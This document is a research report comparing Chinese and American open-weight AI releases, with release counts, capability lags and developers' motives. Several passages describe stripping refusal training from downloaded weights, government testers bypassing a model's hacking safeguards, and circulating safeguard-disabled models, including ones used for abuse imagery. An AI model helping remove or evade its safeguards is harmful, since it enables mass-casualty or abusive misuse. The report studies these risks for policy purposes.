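# Open-weight AI releases by Chinese and US developers, and what they show about each country's governance of catastrophic risk

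## What publishing a model's weights means for safety

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for the public to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A closed model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through an app or a programming interface (API) that the developer controls. As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed, though practice in both countries has shifted within months. People often infer from this that China must be handling the gravest dangers of AI badly, and judging that inference requires some understanding of what publishing the weights changes.

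### Weights and degrees of openness

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries. The trained model is a set of files that can be copied for almost nothing.

Most open-weight models are not open source by the standard of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, though companies and journalists often call them that. Its AI definition requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the complete training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers of open-weight models usually keep the data and training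 code to themselves, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, also restrict use through the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticises the "open source" label for making these releases sound more transparent than they are. The distinction matters less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and change its behaviour.

Developers can also open a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai, a Beijing company, released its GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights last. Z.ai staff co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's own account. A model's release delay is the time between its first availability in any form and the publication of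 its weights.

### One harmful request, by two routes

If someone with no laboratory training asks a model on a closed service for help producing a dangerous virus, the request faces a series of barriers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models the company launched in July, describes these barriers in unusual detail.

A user first needs an account, and OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological help for organisations it has vetted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company's later model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses a wider range of requests from users already flagged as high-risk. A fast filter then scans the conversation and passes anything that touches on biology or hacking to a slower model, which compares it with a catalogue of threats and can block the answer. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Judged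 on its own responses alone, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the family, gave safe responses to 94.3 percent of the prompts in the most severe biological category. If the model starts to answer a harmful request anyway, software that monitors its internal activity can pause the text partway through while a separate check determines whether to stop it. The filters flagged 94.8 percent of the biological cases in a test set that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult.

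After a conversation ends, automated systems look for patterns across the user's conversations, staff review some accounts by hand, and OpenAI can suspend or ban the user. OpenAI reasons that a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so frequent refusals or a ban would hinder the attempt even if some safeguards sometimes failed. It can also fix safeguards that fail. In one internal campaign, an automated attack on the safeguards against hacking succeeded 10 percent of the time before OpenAI changed them and never afterward.

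A company that runs a closed service can notice misuse and respond to it, but people can still get around its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found ways around GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, and these worked across many different requests. Its testers had more inside information than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses they reported, but UK AISI expects to find similar ones.

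Nearly everything in this chain is a system-level safeguard, a protection that sits outside the weights. If the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the chain looks like this:

| Protection on a closed service | On a privately run copy |
|---|---|
| Account and identity check | None |
| Filter on the request | Only if the person running the copy installs one |
| Refusal training | Present at download, but removable |
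| Filter on the answer | Only if the person running the copy installs one |
| Monitoring across conversations | None by the developer |
| Suspension or ban | Nothing to suspend |
| Patch | The developer can publish a corrected version, which nobody has to adopt |
| Withdrawal | Impossible for copies already made |

Many people use open-weight models through a website or cloud service, whose operator can filter content and ban users much as OpenAI does. These controls protect the public from casual misuse but do little against a determined person, who can run a private copy of the model instead.

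Refusal training is the only safeguard from a closed service that remains when a developer publishes a model's weights, and it is weak. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, July 2026) describes it as "often easily reversible" for someone with access to the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) goes further, saying that enough additional training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them onerous. Tse and colleagues also cite experiments in which ordinary customisation unintentionally eroded a model's refusals.

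Data filtering and model size can also be obstacles to misuse. If the developer filtered dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learned it and there is no suppressed knowledge to restore, although the user may be able to supply the missing facts from elsewhere. The largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, and Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the danger lies mostly with well-resourced actors. But they acknowledge that this gives limited protection, since one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and share the result with people who couldn't have removed them themselves. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards are already in circulation, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse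 material.

### Why a developer cannot take weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Four months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases because OpenAI could not have reversed the second release. Hugging Face could remove the files, which would stop many casual users from getting the model, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

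Developers who favour openness also accept that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American company Thinking Machines, says so while calling safe open-weight models public goods. Because a developer can always publish a closed model later but cannot undo a release, there is reason to test first. Waiting delays the benefits, however, and irreversibility is no argument against publishing a model that turns out to be harmless.

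### What people gain from open weights

Privacy is the clearest benefit. A hospital can adapt an open-weight model to medical note-taking and run it on its own machines, so patient records never reach the model's developer. Speakers of a language the big companies neglect can train a model further on that language. Security teams responding to an attack can run a model inside their own network.

Publishing weights also helps safety research, because some of it requires examining a model's internal workings, which an ordinary API does not expose. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier, and UK AISI relies on open weights for part of its work on model transparency. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's claims and to run tampering evaluations, which test what a model can do after someone has deliberately altered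 it to remove its safeguards. With a closed model, they depend on whatever access the developer grants. Bengio and colleagues caution that having more people examine a model makes finding a flaw more likely but does not guarantee it.

Open-weight models can also cost less to use. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI calculated a price per task of $15.17 for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. In a second comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, whereas someone running a private copy would pay for hardware instead. Lower prices also help attackers, though most users are not attackers.

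Reducing dependence on a few AI companies may be the largest benefit of open weights, though it is also the hardest to measure. The provider of a closed model can alter or retire it after another company has built a product on it, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. When whole economies depend on closed models, the concern becomes political. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article. Open weights allow more than a handful of firms to use and study existing models, but some dependence remains because somebody still has to pay to train the next one.

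### Catastrophic risk and marginal risk

Catastrophic risk means the risk that people use AI to cause mass casualties, or that humans lose control of AI systems. Lists of specific dangers differ slightly. OpenAI plans for the risk of novices making known biological weapons, and for cyberattacks on industrial control systems, widely used software and international banking. Tse and colleagues set red lines for biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. But they leave loss of control out of their analysis of open weights because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The main argument against publishing weights is therefore that people could misuse the models.

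Catastrophic-risk governance is the rules, institutions and company practices meant to prevent catastrophic outcomes. It includes laws, government testers such as UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and company practices such as internal safety testing and deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

The safety effect of publishing a model's weights depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk added beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. OpenAI's gpt-oss release of August 2025 seems to have added little. OpenAI retrained the model for harmful purposes as a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that it found even the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. This is a developer's judgement of its own product, but the test at least addressed the right question of what an attacker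 could get out of the weights.

Publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra would have let anyone with enough hardware use its most advanced hacking abilities without the safeguards, at a time when open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by some months. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model, with the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company kept the weights private, delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

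The Astra case also shows why the concept can be hard to apply. Publishing the weights has to be compared with what an attacker could really obtain otherwise. OpenAI began selling access to Astra that same month, but access subject to refusals, reporting and bans is a poor substitute for a model without them, and treating the two as equivalent would miss what publication adds. Each release may also add only a little risk to the one before, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of such steps can raise the total risk substantially even when every step looked acceptable.

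In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking comfort from this. They were right to do so, partly because the models of that time were far weaker than those now available for download.

### The developers

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models, and the Chinese start-up Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which grew out of research at Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models.

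Meta, the owner of Facebook, became the best-known US publisher of weights through its Llama models. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on closed models, and gpt-oss was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Google keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes the weights of a separate family called Gemma. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps its models closed and is included in this report mainly for comparison.

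A developer's flagship at a given date is the most capable model it has made available in any form. The developer's flagship share is the fraction of its successive flagships whose weights it published within a stated time. This is a better measure of openness than a count of releases, because a company can publish the weights of dozens of small models and withhold those of its best one.

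## How often each developer publishes weights, and how strong the published models are

Since January 2025, Alibaba has published the weights of at least eleven general-purpose models, more than its Chinese rivals or the big American companies, but has kept most of its best models closed. DeepSeek has published about half as many, including every flagship it launched in that time. Which company is more open depends on whether one counts all the models published or looks at the share of the best models that were published, and comparisons between countries depend on the same choice.

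### Three measures and a counting rule

The simplest measure is the number of open releases. The table below counts general-purpose language models, including those that accept images or sound, whose weights a developer published between 1 January 2025 and 5 December 2026. Several sizes under one name count as one release. The table excludes dated refreshes, experimental versions and models built for a single job, such as coding or medicine. The totals are minimums, since small releases are easy to miss. They also depend on the counting rules. For example, including coding models would add two to Alibaba's total.

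Flagship share covers only flagships, meaning every separately named general-purpose model that a developer put forward as its best. A flagship counts as published if its weights came out within 30 days of the model's first availability and before the developer launched something stronger. The count leaves out flagships launched after 5 November 2026, because their 30 days had not run out by 5 December. This excludes Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which both launched without weights in November.

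Release delay is the number of days a developer could watch its model in use before publishing the weights and giving up control of it. The measure covers only models whose weights were eventually published, so it can make a company that withholds its best models look more open than it is. Google's Gemma models, for example, have a delay of zero, the same as DeepSeek's flagships, because their weights are downloadable from the first day.

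| Developer | Open releases (at least) | Flagships published | Release delay for flagships | Best published model, and anything stronger on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 11 | 2 or 3 of 8 | None for Qwen3; 24 days for Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8; Qwen4-Max is closed |
| Z.ai | 8 | 7 of 7 | Little or none until GLM-5.3, which came out in stages | GLM-5.3; GLM-5.4 launched closed |
| Moonshot | 6 | 6 of 7 | None until 2026; then 11 and 12 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro; nothing stronger |
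| DeepSeek | 5 | 4 of 4 | None | V4 and V4.1 models; nothing stronger |
| Meta | 3 | 1 of 5 | None for Llama 4; 190 days from Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark Open; Muse Wonder is closed |
| Google | 3 | None | No flagship published | Gemma 4; Gemini 4 is closed |
| OpenAI | 1 | None | No flagship published | gpt-oss-120b; GPT-6.2 is closed |

Alibaba has the most releases but ranks fourth on flagship share, where DeepSeek and Z.ai tie for first. DeepSeek ranks fourth on number of releases. Flagship share also depends on the 30-day limit. With a seven-day limit, Moonshot would fall from six of seven to four of seven, because it now waits almost two weeks before publishing, while DeepSeek's figure would not change.

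### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek has the most consistent record of publishing weights. It published V3 in December 2024, R1 on 20 January 2025, V3.1 that August and V3.2 that December. It released a preview of V4 in two sizes on 24 April 2026, and the finished versions in July and August. The larger size has 1.6 trillion parameters (another word for weights). V4.1-Flash, published in September, is a smaller model with a newer design. If it were counted as a flagship, DeepSeek's share would be five of five. The one exception came just before the period, in November 2024, when DeepSeek offered an early reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, only through its chatbot and API. It published the full R1 with its weights two months later.

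Moonshot was still a closed company at the start of 2025, when it launched Kimi K1.5 on the same day as DeepSeek's R1 and did not publish the weights. It has published the weights of every flagship model starting with Kimi K2, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) places in July 2025 in a timeline of key open-weight models. It released the weights of the last two some days after the models became available. Kimi K3 became available on 16 July 2026, and its weights followed on 27 July. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training after the initial stage, became available on 23 October. Moonshot promised on the Kimi website that day to release the full weights by 4 November, and it did.

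Z.ai made the same switch in the same month, July 2025, when it released GLM-4.5 with its weights. Its 2024 flagships, GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, were closed, and the public could download only a much smaller related model. After GLM-4.5, Z.ai published the weights of six more flagships, the latest being GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It may now be changing its practice again. When GLM-5.4 appeared on 23 November 2026, the programmer Simon Willison found that he could use it only through Z.ai's coding subscription (*GLM-5.4*, 2026). Z.ai said it would publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening" but gave no date, whereas Moonshot had given a specific one.

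Alibaba releases both open-weight and closed models, and its strongest model has sometimes been open and sometimes closed.

| Alibaba flagship | First available | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 29 January 2025 | Withheld |
| Qwen3 | 28 April 2025 | Published the same day |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Withheld |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 26 January 2026 | Withheld |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | February 2026 | Withheld, but Alibaba published a large Qwen3.5 alongside it |
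| Qwen3.6-Plus | April 2026 | Withheld; a much smaller Qwen3.6 followed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Withheld |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19 July 2026, as a preview | Published 12 August 2026 |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | None at launch |

The first table lists "2 or 3" because Qwen3.5 can be counted in two ways. Alibaba published a model with 397 billion parameters while selling a closed one, Qwen3.5-Plus. Readers who regard the two as versions of one model would count the flagship as published.

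Counting Qwen3.8 as published also takes some judgement, because the downloadable version, with 2.4 trillion parameters, lacks the image input of the version Alibaba sells and cannot switch off its step-by-step reasoning. It is still close enough to count, and it was among the strongest models anyone could download that August. Before it, Alibaba had withheld the weights of five flagships in a row, or two if Qwen3.5 counts as published. In June 2026 Alibaba seemed to be moving away from publishing its best models, but in mid-August it published one close to its best. Qwen4-Max doesn't yet show whether Alibaba will keep doing so, because it was only 19 days old on 5 December, and Alibaba had taken 24 days to publish Qwen3.8-Max.

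Several other Chinese companies differ in which models they publish and how soon. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, kept its leading Ernie models closed until 30 June 2025, when it published the weights of the Ernie 4.5 family, 106 days after launch. By then it was already selling a stronger Turbo version, and it kept Ernie 5.0 closed at that model's launch in November. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built its Doubao chatbot on closed models and published a separate 36-billion-parameter model in August 2025. The phone maker Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro as a closed model in March 2026, then published the weights of its successor less than six weeks later. Meituan, a food-delivery company, published a model of 1.6 trillion parameters in June 2026.

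### The American developers

Meta was once the main publisher of strong open-weight models across China and the US. In February 2023, it gave the first Llama only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. From Llama 2 in July 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025, it published the weights of its best available language models. It announced a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but never released it in any form.

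For the next sixteen months, Meta published no weights for a new general-purpose language model. In April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark, whose weights it did not publish. It resumed publishing weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse, meaning that it trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Muse Glimmer can run on a single data-centre chip.

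Muse Spark Open, published on 15 October, is a far bigger step at 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as the open-weight version of Muse Spark, with extra safety training. But Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best model. Three days earlier, the company had launched Muse Wonder and a fuller version of it, and offered both through its API. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents them as the company's most capable models.

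The second condition in the flagship rule was written for this case. Meta had updated Muse Spark twice since April, and a rule that ignored Muse Wonder might count the latest update as published in time, giving Meta a share of two in five. But Meta opened Muse Spark once it had a better model, Muse Wonder, to sell. The flagship share of one in five still doesn't reflect that Meta, after publishing nothing comparable for a year and a half, now offers the public a large and recent model.

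OpenAI has rarely published the weights of its language models. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November. It then kept every language model closed until 5 August 2025, when it published gpt-oss in two sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger one performs close to o4-mini on core reasoning tests. That was a strong result for an open-weight model, but o4-mini was the smaller of the two reasoning models OpenAI had launched that April, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss.

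OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose open-weight successor to gpt-oss. It published gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, but that is a specialised tool for moderating content. For late September to early November 2026, OpenAI's website lists only GPT-6 models and an image generator, all for use through the company's own services. Lambert's timeline, from late October, lists only gpt-oss for OpenAI. The best OpenAI model that anyone could download was therefore sixteen months old on 5 December 2026.

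Google has released Gemma models regularly since February 2024, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 3n in 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026, but has kept Gemini closed. The largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion parameters, about one-ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. Size is a poor guide to ability across different designs, but a gap that wide means Google never intended Gemma to replace Gemini.

Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model. Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, in June 2026, and Lambert notes that it also releases much of the Nemotron training data. Thinking Machines published its flagship, Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has waited the longest between launching a model and publishing its weights. It published Grok-2 in August 2025, a year after launch, when it was already selling several stronger Grok models.

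Amazon is the newest American publisher of open weights. Its earlier Nova models were closed, but it released Ergo with open weights on 1 December 2026, 47 days after Meta claimed the American lead for Muse Spark Open. Amazon (2026) ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reports. On one of them, DeepSWE, Ergo scored 74.2, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 67.3, and Muse Spark Open 56.6.

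### How strong the published models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), measures the strength of open-weight models by how many days they lag behind closed ones. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The lag runs from the day a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public. For instance, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

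| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag between open-weight and closed models has not shrunk steadily, and in 2024 Meta was about as close behind as Moonshot is now. The lag also grows by a day every day between releases. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model and was 93 days behind. It scored 337, while the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that closed models had reached 177 days earlier, which put it about three months behind the best Chinese one.

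Part of each lag comes from the developer's delay in releasing the weights. Moonshot's customers could use K3.1 Pro on 23 October, when it was 52 days behind, and the other 12 days of its lag passed before the company released the weights. Raschka's method compares only models available to the public. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept in-house, in which case the true lag is longer.

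Other methods produce similar estimates. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, cites an average gap of about four months on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate of 4.4 months is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, a measure largely independent of exam-style scores. According to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on another Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figures are no more favourable to open-weight models than Raschka's.

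A single number of months hides large differences between kinds of work. Amazon tested several models side by side when it launched Ergo.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM-5.3 | Muse Spark Open | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
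| Amazon's private software tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 28.1 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

On the public software test, the best open-weight model beats both closed ones. On the scientific tasks, it scores about half as much as GPT-6 Astra, and the other open-weight models score far lower. The closed models are also well ahead on the private tasks, which Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data and which outside developers are unlikely to have trained on. Amazon is not a neutral evaluator, because it competes with Moonshot and is a large investor in Anthropic. Still, the results fit a common suspicion that open-weight models look closest to the frontier on the tests that all developers train for.

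Chinese developers lead in open-weight models only among the very largest ones. Hugging Face used published scores to compare Muse Glimmer with Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, all at around 30 billion parameters. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Qwen3.6 scored 77.2, Muse Glimmer 76.0 and Gemma 4 66.6. Muse Glimmer led on several other tests. A company that wants to run a model on one machine can therefore pick an American one without losing much.

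### Downloads and derivatives

Alibaba's Qwen models are widely downloaded and adapted. Hugging Face lists more than 200,000 variants of them, most made by people outside Alibaba, and one small Qwen model that reads images has been downloaded more than 18 million times. DeepSeek's models get more use through paid services. On OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, they processed 14.37 trillion tokens (word fragments) between November 2024 and November 2025, more than any other open-weight family.

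Other developers also build products on published weights. The American coding company Cursor based its Composer 2.5 model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and its competitor Cognition started from Kimi K2.7. Both companies kept their own versions closed. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme announced that it would replace Llama with Qwen as the basis of its model for South-East Asian languages.

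These figures measure adoption, which can be high even when a developer withholds its best models or has stopped publishing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was a popular download while the company's flagship share stayed at zero. Llama models stayed available throughout the sixteen months in which Meta published no successor, so their totals could keep rising. Small models also get far more downloads than flagships because almost anyone can run them. Automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. Derivative counts partly reflect how useful and how freely licensed a model is, but they are weak evidence of whether the developer published its best one.

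Adoption matters for safety in one respect, because more people want to remove the safeguards from popular models. But 18 million copies of a tiny image-reading model probably add less to catastrophic risk than a few hundred copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Variation within each country

In both countries, developers range from those that keep their main models closed to those that publish the weights of all their flagships. Among Chinese developers, ByteDance keeps its main models closed, Alibaba has published about a third of its flagships, and DeepSeek has published all of its own. Among American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published no flagship in the period, Meta has published one of five, and Thinking Machines released Inkling openly from the start. On average, Chinese developers publish a larger share of their flagships, and the difference is large among the companies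 with the strongest models. The four Chinese developers in the first table published 19 or 20 of 26 flagships, while the three American ones published only Llama 4.

That contrast is also quite new. At the end of January 2025, DeepSeek was the only one of the four Chinese developers that let the public download its best model, and Meta was the only one of the three American developers that did. Moonshot and Z.ai began doing so in July 2025, and Meta stopped in April 2026. By the start of December 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot had their best models available for download, none of the three American companies did, and Alibaba and Z.ai had each just launched a new flagship without releasing its weights.

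## Why developers publish or withhold weights

Z.ai switched from closed flagships to open ones in 2025 and may now be switching back. The company explained the first change as a way to win customers, though its view of catastrophic risk may also have shifted. If commercial reasons explain most decisions to publish, a company's openness is weak evidence of how seriously it takes that risk. The same caution applies to American companies that keep their models closed, because doing so protects their income as well as the public.

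### Trust, fame and recruits

In ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, an interview from November 2025, Z.ai's director of product, Li Zixuan, gave contributing to research as the company's first reason for publishing weights. He also said that Z.ai has trouble selling API access to American businesses, because they want their data stored in the United States and won't send it to a Chinese company. Once Z.ai publishes the weights, those businesses can run the model on their own chips or pay an American hosting company to run it. Lambert, one of the interviewers, said he could not sign up for a Chinese API at work but used several Chinese models when training his own.

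Z.ai assumed that its business was selling closed models directly to Chinese companies until DeepSeek's R1 changed its view. Li said the company realised that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still earn something from the API. Fame in America also helps in China, because Chinese technology media follow what prominent Americans say about Chinese models, and Chinese business customers consider a developer's global standing. However, customers keep asking Li why they should pay Z.ai for a model they can run themselves. He answers that Z.ai offers faster service, extra tools and a coding subscription.

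DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural act than a commercial one" in a remark quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *“Stop Fare Evasion Now,” Criticized by China*. He also spoke of the satisfaction of having other engineers follow one's work. That satisfaction probably helps with hiring too. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could help them find investors and staff.

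DeepSeek's idealism has not stopped it from earning money. The company earns nothing when a business installs its models privately, but its own analysis from February 2025, cited in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, put income from R1's API at $562,027 a day, with a profit more than five times the running cost. Liang expects that rival developers will eventually differ only in how soon they reach a given level and how cheaply they can serve models at that level, according to The Low Down's partial translation of a meeting with investors. If he is right, a company that runs its models more cheaply than anyone else can publish the weights and keep most of its customers.

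### Scarce chips and US export controls

A developer needs chips both to train its next model and to run its current one. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have fewer for both. If a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, hosting companies in other countries can run the model for some of its users, on chips that the developer could not buy.

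Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 shows why a developer short of computing capacity might publish its weights. Three days after the launch in July 2026, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscriptions. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that publishing the weights would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies had built. Moonshot did not answer the magazine's questions, so this is an outsider's interpretation of its motives.

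China's shortage of computing power is severe, though its size is uncertain. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Liang told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5 percent of US computing power and is two years behind as a result. The figure comes from leaked minutes that Liang has not confirmed, although ChinaTalk reports that the leak angered him enough to pause a funding round. Other measures also suggest a wide gap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, puts 2025 capital spending at $350 billion or more for four large American technology companies and under $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though it also cites an estimate of up to $98 billion for China. By its figures, xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

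It is harder to show that the export controls caused Chinese openness. Chan says they made open weights more attractive but do not fully explain the choice, and Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity. The timing suggests the controls were at most part of the cause. They had been in force for almost three years when Moonshot and Z.ai began publishing their flagships in July 2025, and Li attributes Z.ai's change to R1. Meta published Llama without facing such restrictions, and ByteDance keeps its main models closed despite facing them. However, Li says bigger companies have more chips, so ByteDance may have less need for other people's chips.

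Chip export controls probably strengthened a motive for publishing weights that DeepSeek's R1 had already made visible. This conclusion rests on developers' statements and expert judgement, because nobody can observe what Moonshot would have done with enough chips.

The controls may also encourage openness by pushing China to develop its own chips. Cheung and Wang argue that once weights are public, any Chinese chipmaker can adapt its hardware and software to run the model well. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, and ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support the domestic industry. But DeepSeek could have given Huawei the weights privately, so the need for Chinese chips explains its cooperation with Huawei better than it explains publishing the weights.

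Cheung and Wang also suggest that Chinese developers make up for scarce hardware by letting programmers around the world improve their models. Some of those improvements get back to the developers, but others don't, such as those in the closed coding models that Cursor and Cognition built on Kimi.

### The dispute inside Alibaba

Alibaba already had a large cloud business in January 2026, when Chinese media reported that its technical staff and managers disagreed over how much to publish. The technical staff reportedly wanted to release weights in full, while managers gave more importance to income from the API.

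Developers have commercial reasons both to publish weights and to withhold them. According to Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that the company makes money from open Qwen models because people rent its servers to train and run them. But customers can also run those models on a competitor's servers, whereas Alibaba collects the income from every use of a model that only it supplies.

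The argument intensified around the lunar new year, when MiniMax, Z.ai and Moonshot released models that beat Qwen at coding. Senior managers pressed Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, about the resources going into open models, according to the Financial Times article *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*. A person familiar with Alibaba's strategy told the newspaper that Lin's team had focused too much on benchmark rankings and open source, which "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Lin resigned in March.

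It is unclear how much the dispute had to do with Lin's resignation. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) links the departures to a reorganisation that would have split the Qwen team and reduced Lin's role. An insider quoted in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* blamed competition between internal teams. Cheung and Wang suggest that the January dispute may have contributed to the departure of a different executive, Zhou Jingren. But in March, VentureBeat (2026) published a staff message in which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted Lin's resignation and announced that Zhou would continue to lead the laboratory.

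Wu also promised to keep the open-source strategy. Alibaba has since published one flagship and withheld others, so neither side has won. The dispute shows that a developer can withhold weights mainly because of revenue. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the managers who wanted fewer open releases were worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### What American companies protect

A company that keeps its weights private controls who supplies the model and at what price. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 had the same score on an Artificial Analysis index, but Luong gives their average prices as $4.81 and $1.20 per million tokens. Part of that difference is what customers pay for reliability and a familiar brand, but OpenAI would struggle to charge four times as much if any hosting company could offer GPT-5.2. Luong adds that private weights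 help American companies guard trade secrets about how they train their models.

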